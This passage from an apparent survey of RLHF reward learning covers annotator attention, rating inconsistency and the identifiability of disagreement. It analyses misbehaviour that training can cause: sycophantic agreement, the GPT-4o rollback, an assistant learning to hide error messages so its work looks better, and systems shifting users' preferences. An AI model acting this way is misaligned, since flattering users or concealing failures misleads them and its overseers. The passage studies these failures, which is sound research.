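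Outside a game, annotators have no agreed way to score responses, so training them how to choose may also teach them what to value. For example, if a developer trained annotators to always pick the longer response, a reward model based on length would predict their choices perfectly. A close fit therefore shows that annotators followed the rule they were taught, but not that the rule reflects what they care about.

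Training people to choose as the model assumes doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving in the game used for the study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. They could detect the failure because the game has a known score, which a developer asking for tactful or insightful responses does not have.

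### Close calls and hidden differences

Even when an annotator compares finished responses, she may overlook what matters most about them. A polished answer with a subtle error can look as good as a correct one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds that she picks response i over response j as

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij(u_i − u_j).

Here u is the utility she would assign after considering everything relevant. The choice sharpness β_ij now varies from pair to pair, and is low when the important difference is hard to notice. The default η_ij is a bias toward one response regardless of its quality, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. Xing motivates the equation with an economic theory of how people ration their attention, but adopts it as a working assumption and doesn't fully derive it from that theory.

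Suppose the annotator picks A over B 60% of the time, which is log odds of 0.405. The responses may be nearly equal, with A better by 0.405, β = 1 and no default. A may be better by 4.05, but with the difference so hard to see that β is only 0.1. Or B may be better by 1, with β = 1 and a default of 1.405 toward A because it sounds more confident. All three explanations predict 60%, so repeating the comparison would not distinguish them, however many times she made it.

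Xing proves that this happens for every set of comparisons. Take any utilities v and any nonnegative values of β_ij, and set

η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij(v_i − v_j).

Substituting this into the model gives the observed ℓ_ij for any v. In the last explanation above, the default is 0.405 − 1 × (−1) = 1.405. So if defaults are unrestricted, the comparisons don't rule out any utilities.

If the developer can assume there are no defaults, the comparisons reveal which response is better. The model then requires β_ij = ℓ_ij/(v_i − v_j). Since β cannot be negative, if the annotator picks A over B more than half the time, A must be better, but its advantage could be any positive number. Using a larger reward model does not remove this ambiguity. A prior assumption about utilities would determine the size of the advantage, but that size would come from the assumption rather than the data.

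Uneven attention can make the Bradley-Terry model rank responses wrongly even when the annotator usually picks the better response in every pair. In an example adapted from Xing, responses A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The annotator picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because B's advantage over C is obvious and A's advantages are subtle. The log odds are about 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so under the Bradley-Terry model they should be 2.4 for A over C. The observed value is only 0.4, so no scores fit all three comparisons exactly. When each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. With equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.1, the trained policy would produce B more than three times as often as A.

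Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. Suppose one response is better by 1, there is no default, and the developer knows β but not which response is better. Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better response with a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 comparisons at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1.

Xing analyzed 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers, and found slightly more inconsistency than chance would produce if each model had one fixed score. But the votes came from many people with different prompts, and differences in taste could produce the same pattern even if every voter paid attention.

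### Separating attention from utility

Some defaults, such as favoring a response because of its position, are easy to measure. If the annotator picks A 80% of the time when it appears first and 40% when it appears second, the log odds are 1.39 and −0.41. If order affects nothing else, averaging them removes the position effect and gives 0.49, which corresponds to picking A 62% of the time. But swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for confident or well-formatted responses, because those features stay with the response wherever it appears. To measure their effect, the developer would have to vary the style while keeping the substance fixed.

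Finding differences that annotators overlook requires helping them look more closely, such as by giving them more time or a tool that checks facts. Suppose an annotator picks answer A over answer B 55% of the time, but 95% of the time when the passages where they conflict are marked. Unless the marking pushed her toward A in some other way, she had been missing a real difference. If she still picks A 55% of the time, the answers are probably close, unless the marking missed what mattered.

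Even a successful intervention doesn't reveal the size of the utility gap. In this example, the log odds rise from 0.20 to 2.94, so if there is no default, β must have risen about fifteenfold. To calculate the gap, the developer would also need to know β, perhaps from equally hard comparisons with known gaps.

Xing could measure β directly in an existing experiment where 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. β, the effect of a given gap on the log odds, varied sixfold between people. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the gap, but response times fell from an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

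But judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and a quick answer about an essay may only mean that the annotator didn't read it. In the ResponseRank experiments, response times did not improve reward models trained on real language-model comparisons. Xing also found that people tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, but it is unclear whether looking influenced their choices or followed them.

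### When the same person gives different answers

The attention model still assumes that an annotator has a settled utility that she can discover by looking carefully enough. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this, citing decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Random answers do limited damage because, over many comparisons, they imply no difference in utility. The greater danger is that wording or presentation pushes such answers in one direction and creates the appearance of a preference.

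Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent when the same annotator rated two similar prompts at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

That figure is hard to interpret. The ratings covered only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a large gap could be correct. The paper's numbers also conflict. It reports about 255 gaps of 16 to 30 points for those four pairs alone, which is more than its total of 240.

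The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent provide better evidence. In 47 of the 281 pairs of ratings on these prompts (16.7%), the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the annotators at the median of a broader inconsistency score. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The 13-point difference is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the effect of excluding annotators. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, excluding one would shift the average by about 6.6 points.

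These results don't show that the inconsistent annotators were too lenient. Someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern. Excluding the same number of people at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for the full 18.6%.

The PluriHarms ratings also differ from RLHF data because annotators judged the harmfulness of prompts and never compared responses. A person's use of a rating scale can change over time without affecting her comparisons. If she scores two responses 70 and 50 one day and 50 and 30 the next, both ratings have fallen by 20 points, but she still prefers the first response. A forced choice, however, can hide indifference, since she has to pick one response even if she finds them equally good.

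PRISM, another dataset in the paper, is closer to RLHF because annotators scored a model's responses. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases where an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, but they selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

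A more direct test would be to show annotators some of the same response pairs again later, with the order swapped or the prompt reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items could reveal how reliable the answers are. It is still unclear whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

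## Do people prefer what alignment is meant to achieve?

If every annotator chose consistently and the reward model captured their preferences exactly, the problems of the last two sections would be solved, and optimizing the reward would give people more of what they choose. But people sometimes choose a false answer because it agrees with them, or approve of work whose failures they cannot see, and in those cases optimizing the reward more effectively makes the model's output worse.

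### When agreement earns reward

A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's mistaken belief. For example, a user might say she thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise and ask whether that's true. Muscle doesn't turn into fat, but an annotator may still prefer a response that agrees with her.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such agreement more common. Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/λ). The KL-regularized policy multiplies each response's reference probability by w(y) and divides by E[w], where E is the average over the reference model's responses. The probability of agreement is therefore E[g] before training and E[gw]/E[w] afterwards, and the difference is

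(E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

Since E[w] is always positive, agreement rises exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model agrees with the user 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing responses and 0 for corrections. At λ = 1, the weights are 2.72 for agreement and 1 for correction. The average weight is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52, so the trained policy agrees 0.82/1.52 = 54% of the time. At λ = 0.5 it agrees 76% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.9%.

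Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model is confident of the right answer. This holds only if the optimization is weak. If a reference model agrees 1% of the time, optimization would raise that rate to 2.7% at λ = 1 and to 99.6% at λ = 0.1.

The average reward of each group doesn't always predict whether agreement rises or falls, because the exponential gives extra weight to unusually high rewards. Suppose agreement still has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are exceptionally clear, have a reward of 3. Corrections then average only 0.3. Under weak optimization (λ = 2), agreement rises from 30% to 34%. Under stronger optimization (λ = 0.5), the clear corrections dominate and agreement falls to 7%. Agreement can also rise when corrections have the higher average reward, if a few sycophantic responses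 are very appealing.

### Where the advantage comes from

If annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward advantage of agreement equals the average log odds that they pick an agreeing response over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log odds are −0.09, so weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement.

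Annotators might favor agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief it contains.

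To see how often real reward models favor agreement, they took factual questions from existing benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

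Agreeing with the user's error earned a higher average reward than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so encouraging prose could account for some of the higher rewards for agreement.

They then tested whether the reward gap predicted behavior, using best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If a model agrees with the user 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores even slightly higher than every correction, the best of four responses agrees 76% of the time. The responses in the experiment came from a separate 8-billion-parameter model without the special instructions. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement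 and fell where it had favored correction, as the theory predicts.

A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original across all the prompts. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because it compares only one pair of models. Also, a reward that favors correction on most prompts would raise sycophancy overall only if the increases on the remaining prompts outweighed the decreases elsewhere.

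### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. If m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/λ) among the reference model's agreeing and correcting responses, the penalty for a prompt is

max(0, λ log(m₁/m₀)).

In the first example the penalty is log 2.72 = 1, which cancels the advantage and returns agreement to 30%. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty does not change the relative odds within each group of responses, so training can still favor a clear correction over a muddled one.

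This prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but the policy in the example still endorses the false belief 30% of the time. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time on two prompts, and agreement has a reward advantage of 2 on one and 0 on the other. At λ = 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average at 30%, but the policy agrees 49% of the time on the first prompt and 11% on the second.

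The method also needs a way to detect agreement, and developers must know which beliefs are false. They can know this for benchmark questions with established answers, but it is much harder for questions on which annotators are mistaken. Training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to imply agreement in ways the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, so the general approach has some experimental support. Shapira and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, and they have not tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

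### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had judged the behavior unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

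The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

These accounts fit Shapira and colleagues' theory but can't confirm it. OpenAI made several changes at once, and neither post reports a version trained with every change except the thumbs ratings. These ratings also differ from the paired comparisons in the theory. If the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, the relative weight of the signals mattered, along with the bias in any one of them.

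The tests before release are clearer evidence that approval can mislead. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and measuring approval would not reveal flattery that users liked.

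*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measures this gap between approval and effect. In its experiment with hypothetical conflicts, sycophantic responses raised people's ratings of response quality by 0.63 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.82. They also raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34. The experiment recorded intentions rather than later behavior, and people may sometimes have been justified in not repairing the conflict. But a developer who looked only at quality ratings would have seen an improvement and missed the other effects.

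### Judging work that annotators cannot see

An annotator who wants only the truth can still reward a false impression if she doesn't see everything that happened. An AI agent may read hundreds of web pages or run thousands of commands, then present a short summary. This is different from overlooking visible differences because of limited attention, since the missing information never reaches the annotator.

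*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the annotator forms beliefs about what happened from what she observes, then chooses according to the return she expects. RLHF as usually practiced treats her choices as judgments of what really happened. It therefore learns the return that each run appears to have and trains the policy to maximize that apparent return.

Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its average apparent return. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates its runs, counting the others as zero, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

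J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy that is best in appearance but not in reality has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is best in reality but not in appearance, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by causing more overestimation. They call the second overjustification, because the policy sacrifices real performance to avoid looking worse than it is. Their theorem, which also applies to DPO, assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

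Both failures appear in simple software tasks. Suppose an assistant can try to install a package, and the attempt works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −6. Trying openly is therefore worth 0.5 on average, while trying with error messages hidden is worth 0. If the annotator sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 50% chance that it tried nothing, which would be worth 0. An empty log therefore looks worth −3 to her, and hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5 on average. This is more than the 0.5 for trying openly, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors.

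More suspicion would fix the problem in this example. If the annotator thought there was a 90% chance of a hidden failure, they would value hiding errors at only 0.3, less than trying openly. But suspicion can also cause overjustification. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 6, but normally leaves no message. The annotator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant skipped it, so they value it at only 3. A long, tedious log proves that the installation succeeded but lowers its value to 5. RLHF trains the assistant to produce the log, although the annotator would have been better off without it.

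If the developer knew the annotator's beliefs, it could fit a reward that explains her choices given what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that this recovers the true return up to a harmless constant in the long-log case. The developer could use her choices to infer how good she thinks an empty log is, and her beliefs to work out how much of that estimate comes from successful installations.

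Hidden errors remain a problem even if the developer knows the annotator's beliefs. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the annotator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer can infer only their average value from her choices. Values of 6 and 6 fit those choices, but so do 106 for a success where the assistant would have hidden an error and −94 for one where it would not. A developer who happened to learn the second pair would train the assistant to hide errors.

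Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated cases in which the annotator's beliefs were known. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The version that accounted for beliefs found it in three cases, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the data left the answer ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the annotator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

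In practice, nobody can write down what a person believes about every possible state of a large software system. A developer could instead model the person's beliefs about the few things that affect their judgment, such as whether the tests really passed. The developer could also pay for full inspections of some runs and combine them with cheaper partial judgments. Letting annotators question the system would help if its answers were reliable, but Lang and colleagues note that eliciting a model's knowledge is an unsolved problem.

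### Preferences that the system changes

An AI system may change what the annotator judging it wants, even if she sees everything and values honesty. The policy could then affect the reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by allowing a person's way of evaluating actions to change at each step.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates being shown them at −100, and he would not want to see them even if he later became a believer. But seeing them makes him a believer, and from then on he rates them at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will accept the initial loss whenever there are more than two steps. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 0 for leaving him alone.

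Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would also lock in whatever he wanted when training began. If he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him and would try to revive his interest if it faded. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either encourages influence that people may not want or risks ruling out useful help.

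| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections she had before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that path |
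| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves her preferences on their natural path | May permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still permits influence that works immediately |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Someone must decide which one that is |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

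Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, a rule that allows a policy only if none of the person's possible selves would consider it worse than doing nothing. The rule also excludes any policy that could be improved for one self without harming another. A tutor whom a student would value both before and after the lessons would pass. But selves that only manipulation could produce also get a veto, which is one reason the rule can forbid so much.

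Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF most resembles the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore score well by persuading or flattering them. The analogy is imperfect because a single response gives a model little opportunity to change anyone's values, and the annotators are often not the model's users. This kind of influence is a greater concern when developers train on long conversations or on ratings from users who return every day.

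It also complicates OpenAI's plan, announced after the rollback as one of its remedies, to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can expose influence that pleases people at first and later disappoints them, such as clickbait. But it also gives a system more time to change what satisfies people and be rewarded for doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove that maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period will favor causing such a change if the person's average reward afterward could exceed the best achievable without it. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that there are only two possible reward functions and that the change cannot be reversed.

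The mathematics does not distinguish manipulation from education. If we replace the conspiracy theories with music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers could be identical, but many people would want the system to continue. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences does not show whether a system has respected their agency or shaped what they want. To tell these apart, a developer needs a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

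### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some critics conclude that alignment should aim at something other than preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people form them by weighing values and reasons, and sometimes the values can't be reduced to a common scale. Someone choosing between a career in music and one close to her family may think that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. A single reward can't represent this judgment, because it has to score one option higher or give both the same score.

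Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward can work for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort. They object to treating a reward as a summary of everything a person cares about over a lifetime. They also point out that a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't show whether the preferences are acceptable. A person may want help hurting someone, or may have learned to want very little because she has never been offered more.

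They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant would acknowledge when it is unsure what the user wants, and help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. The people affected would have to negotiate what the standard requires.

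On this view, RLHF annotators already judge responses against a standard rather than report their personal preferences. Developers usually ask them how well a response follows instructions or how harmful it is, and seldom which response would be best for their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these goodness-of-a-kind judgments and treat them as evidence about the standard. This fits InstructGPT, whose annotators followed different priorities in training and in the final evaluations. That change is hard to explain if each choice expresses one fixed personal preference, but easy to explain if annotators were applying a standard OpenAI had given them.

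Most of the failures in this section involve preferences that rest on ignorance, and the strongest defense of preferences starts from this fact. A person who likes hearing that her business plan is brilliant would probably want to know that it will bankrupt her. An annotator who approves of an empty log would change her mind if she saw the hidden error. A defender can therefore say that alignment should satisfy informed preferences, meaning those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, or reflective ones, which she would also endorse after careful thought. This view explains why flattery and deception are wrong without giving the developer authority over what is good for the user.

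A defender can also ask where a standard for good assistants would get its authority. If it comes from what people would agree to after discussion, their preferences about how assistants should behave still matter. If it comes from the developer, users may reasonably object to having its values imposed on them. There is also a limited welfare case for optimizing learned preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models RLHF as shifting a system toward outputs with higher learned rewards, and shows that this improves welfare when the objective is stable and aligned with true quality. But when the learned reward departs from true quality, the same process can amplify the error.

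Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because information doesn't settle every conflict. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. Derek before the change and Derek after it could both know all the facts and still disagree about whether an assistant should have encouraged him. A theory based on informed preferences needs another principle to decide between them, such as giving priority to what he wants now.

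The ideal of a good assistant needs such a principle too. Under that ideal, the assistant should support Derek's development without manipulating him, but people could still disagree about whether steady encouragement is support or pressure. So the dispute is partly about where to make the judgment that preferences alone can't supply. We could make it when we set the conditions under which a person's wishes count, as the informed-preference approach does, or when we set a standard for how assistants should treat people.

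Both approaches give developers reason to change how they collect comparisons. An annotator who checks the facts before choosing comes closer to expressing an informed preference, and her choice is better evidence of whether a response was honest. Asking her again after she has experienced the consequences could reveal advice that was pleasant but harmful, though if her answer changed, it would not show whether she had learned something or merely adapted to what the system gave her.

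## Can the data distinguish disagreement from noise?

Two annotators with firm and opposite views produce conflicting labels, and so does a single annotator who can't make up her mind. Once a developer pools everyone's choices, the two cases can look the same.

Suppose a prompt asks for comments on a short story, and response A is blunt while response B is gentle. A thousand annotators each compare them once, and 500 choose A. The annotators may all be indifferent and choose at random, or half of them may always want blunt criticism and the other half never want it. In both populations, a new annotator drawn at random has a 50% chance of choosing A, whatever the earlier ones chose. Any particular set of answers is therefore equally likely to come from either population, and one answer each from a million more annotators would not help to tell the two populations apart.

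The model should behave differently in each case. If nobody cares, either response will do. If there are two camps, each response disappoints half the users, so the model should find out which kind of criticism a user wants. A third possibility is that the annotators guessed, because they had to choose but the prompt didn't say whether the writer was a child or a professional. In that case, the model should ask who wrote the story.

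### What single answers leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much a pooled win rate leaves open. For a given pair of responses, each annotator has a lean, which is the probability that she prefers A minus the probability that she prefers B. She may also have no strict preference, because the responses seem tied or impossible to compare, or because she would rather not judge them. Three numbers then describe the population:

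- the direction μ, which is the average lean;
- persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of the lean between annotators;
- the non-binary share α, which is the average probability of having no strict preference.

If annotators without a preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose, A's pooled win rate is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous single comparisons therefore identify the direction, μ, but only set limits on the other two numbers: α is at most 1 − |μ|, and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within those limits is possible, so neither number is identifiable unless the annotators are unanimous.

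For example, A wins 70% of comparisons in all three of these populations:

| Population | τ | α | Same annotator gives two different answers | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.84 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% | 60% |

Any statistical test that chooses between two of these populations based on the win rate will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

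### Asking twice and allowing abstention

The last two columns of the table show how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts herself when asked the same question twice. The first rate is 42% in every row, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but the second is 42%, 0% or 30%, depending on the population. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates is always τ/2, so repeated questions identify persistent disagreement.

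Repeats don't identify α, because an annotator who has no preference and flips a coin gives the same answers as one whose strict preference changes at random. Letting annotators abstain does identify it, since α is the share who do. But abstentions alone would not separate the first two rows, where everyone is willing to choose, so a developer needs both repeats and abstentions to recover all three numbers. Christiano and colleagues left abstentions out of their data.

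The proof behind these results assumes that an annotator's second answer to the same question is independent of her first, given her lean. If she remembers her first answer and wants to be consistent, noise will be mistaken for a firm preference. Suppose everyone is indifferent, but half the time people repeat their earlier answer. They then contradict themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula gives τ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.

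The assumption that annotators with no preference choose as if flipping a fair coin is also optimistic. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference but pick the longer response when forced to choose, and the rest split evenly. The longer response then wins 70% of comparisons, which wrongly suggests that annotators with a preference favor it.

The amount of data needed could also be a problem. Suppose a developer wants to know, for one pair of responses, whether τ and α are above or below chosen thresholds, and the true values are at least 0.1 away from them. The paper guarantees 95% confidence with about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with an option to abstain, though fewer may be enough. In simulations with somewhat wider margins, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single answers and at most 64 of each other kind per question. The combined data reliably showed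 whether to average out noise, personalize or ask for more information, while single answers alone did little better than chance.

All the validation uses synthetic data generated from the same constructions as the proofs. It confirms the algebra and gives some idea of the sample sizes needed, but it can't show whether real annotators answer independently the second time or abstain only when they have no preference.

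### Recovering types of annotator

A developer who knows that the disagreement is persistent still has to work out what the different annotators want. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask when comparisons reveal this. They describe each response y to a prompt x by a list of features ψ(x, y), such as relevance and style, and give each annotator a list of weights w. An annotator's reward for a response is w·ψ(x, y), the weighted sum of its features, and she chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The developer wants to learn f, the distribution of w across the population.

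If each annotator makes one comparison between two responses, f is not identifiable. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has the opposite weights, −w. If d is the difference between two responses' features, the first wins with probability

½σ(w·d) + ½σ(−w·d) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). This holds for every pair of responses and every w, so comparing more varied responses doesn't help. Mild opponents, bitter opponents and people who are all indifferent give the same data.

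The symmetry of the logistic curve causes the problem. Near zero, σ(t) is approximately ½ + t/4 − t³/48, and the full series has no even powers of t beyond the constant. The average of σ(w·d) over the population therefore depends only on the averages of odd powers of w·d. If the population splits into two equal and opposite camps, those averages are all zero, however strong the camps' views are. Only the averages of even powers could reveal the split.

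Choices among three responses can reveal disagreement that two-way comparisons hide. Suppose the only feature is bluntness, and the story gets a gentle response (−1), a balanced one (0) and a blunt one (1). Two equal camps that give bluntness weights of 2 and −2 split 50–50 in every two-way comparison. But when each annotator picks a favorite from all three, 44% choose the gentle response, 12% the balanced one and 44% the blunt one. With weights of 1 and −1, the shares are 38%, 24% and 38%, and indifferent annotators give a third each. The balanced response's share therefore shows both that there are camps and how far apart they are.

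Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from an econometrics theorem by Fox and others (2012). One choice per annotator identifies f, given unlimited annotators, under four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses. The annotator only has to name her favorite, not rank them all.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero (formally, their possible values include an open set containing zero).
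- An annotator's weights are independent of the features of the responses she sees.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the moments of f to determine it. If m_l is the average of ‖w‖^l, every m_l must be finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet for language models. If every accurate response in the data is also long, no one can tell from annotators' choices whether they prefer accuracy or length. And if annotators write their own prompts, poets will mostly judge poems, so the responses people see will depend on who they are. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave other rewards as an open question.

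The paper presents two-way comparisons as insufficient whenever each person supplies a finite number of them, but its proof covers only one comparison per person. Linking several answers from the same person can help distinguish disagreement from noise. In the story example, an annotator with weight 2 or −2 who compared the gentle and blunt responses twice would give the same answer both times with 96% probability, against 50% for an indifferent annotator. With enough varied comparisons from one annotator, her own weights become identifiable, because each win rate P gives a linear equation, w·d = log(P/(1 − P)). This requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and a single answer to each isn't enough to determine P.

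The negative result also depends on allowing any distribution of weights. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if there are exactly two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, anonymous two-way comparisons of at least five items almost always identify both types and their shares. Counting equations suggests why five items are enough. They give ten pairwise win rates for nine unknowns, which are four free scores for each type and one share. Four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns. The exceptions, such as two equally large camps with exactly opposite scores, have measure zero, so types drawn at random would almost never produce one.

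This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer rarely knows that there are exactly two types, and the theorem assumes exact win rates. If the two types have nearly opposite preferences, all the win rates will be close to 50%, and measuring the small differences from 50% that distinguish one explanation from another could take a very large sample.

The ICML 2026 position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* argues more broadly that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot identify both the subgroups' shares and their preferences, regardless of sample size. In its first demonstration, two simulated subgroups held opposing preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data learned weights close to zero. The model's mean squared error was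 0.008 on the pooled data but 0.06–0.07 within the subgroups. In the second demonstration, the ratio of subgroup error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups became more diverse.

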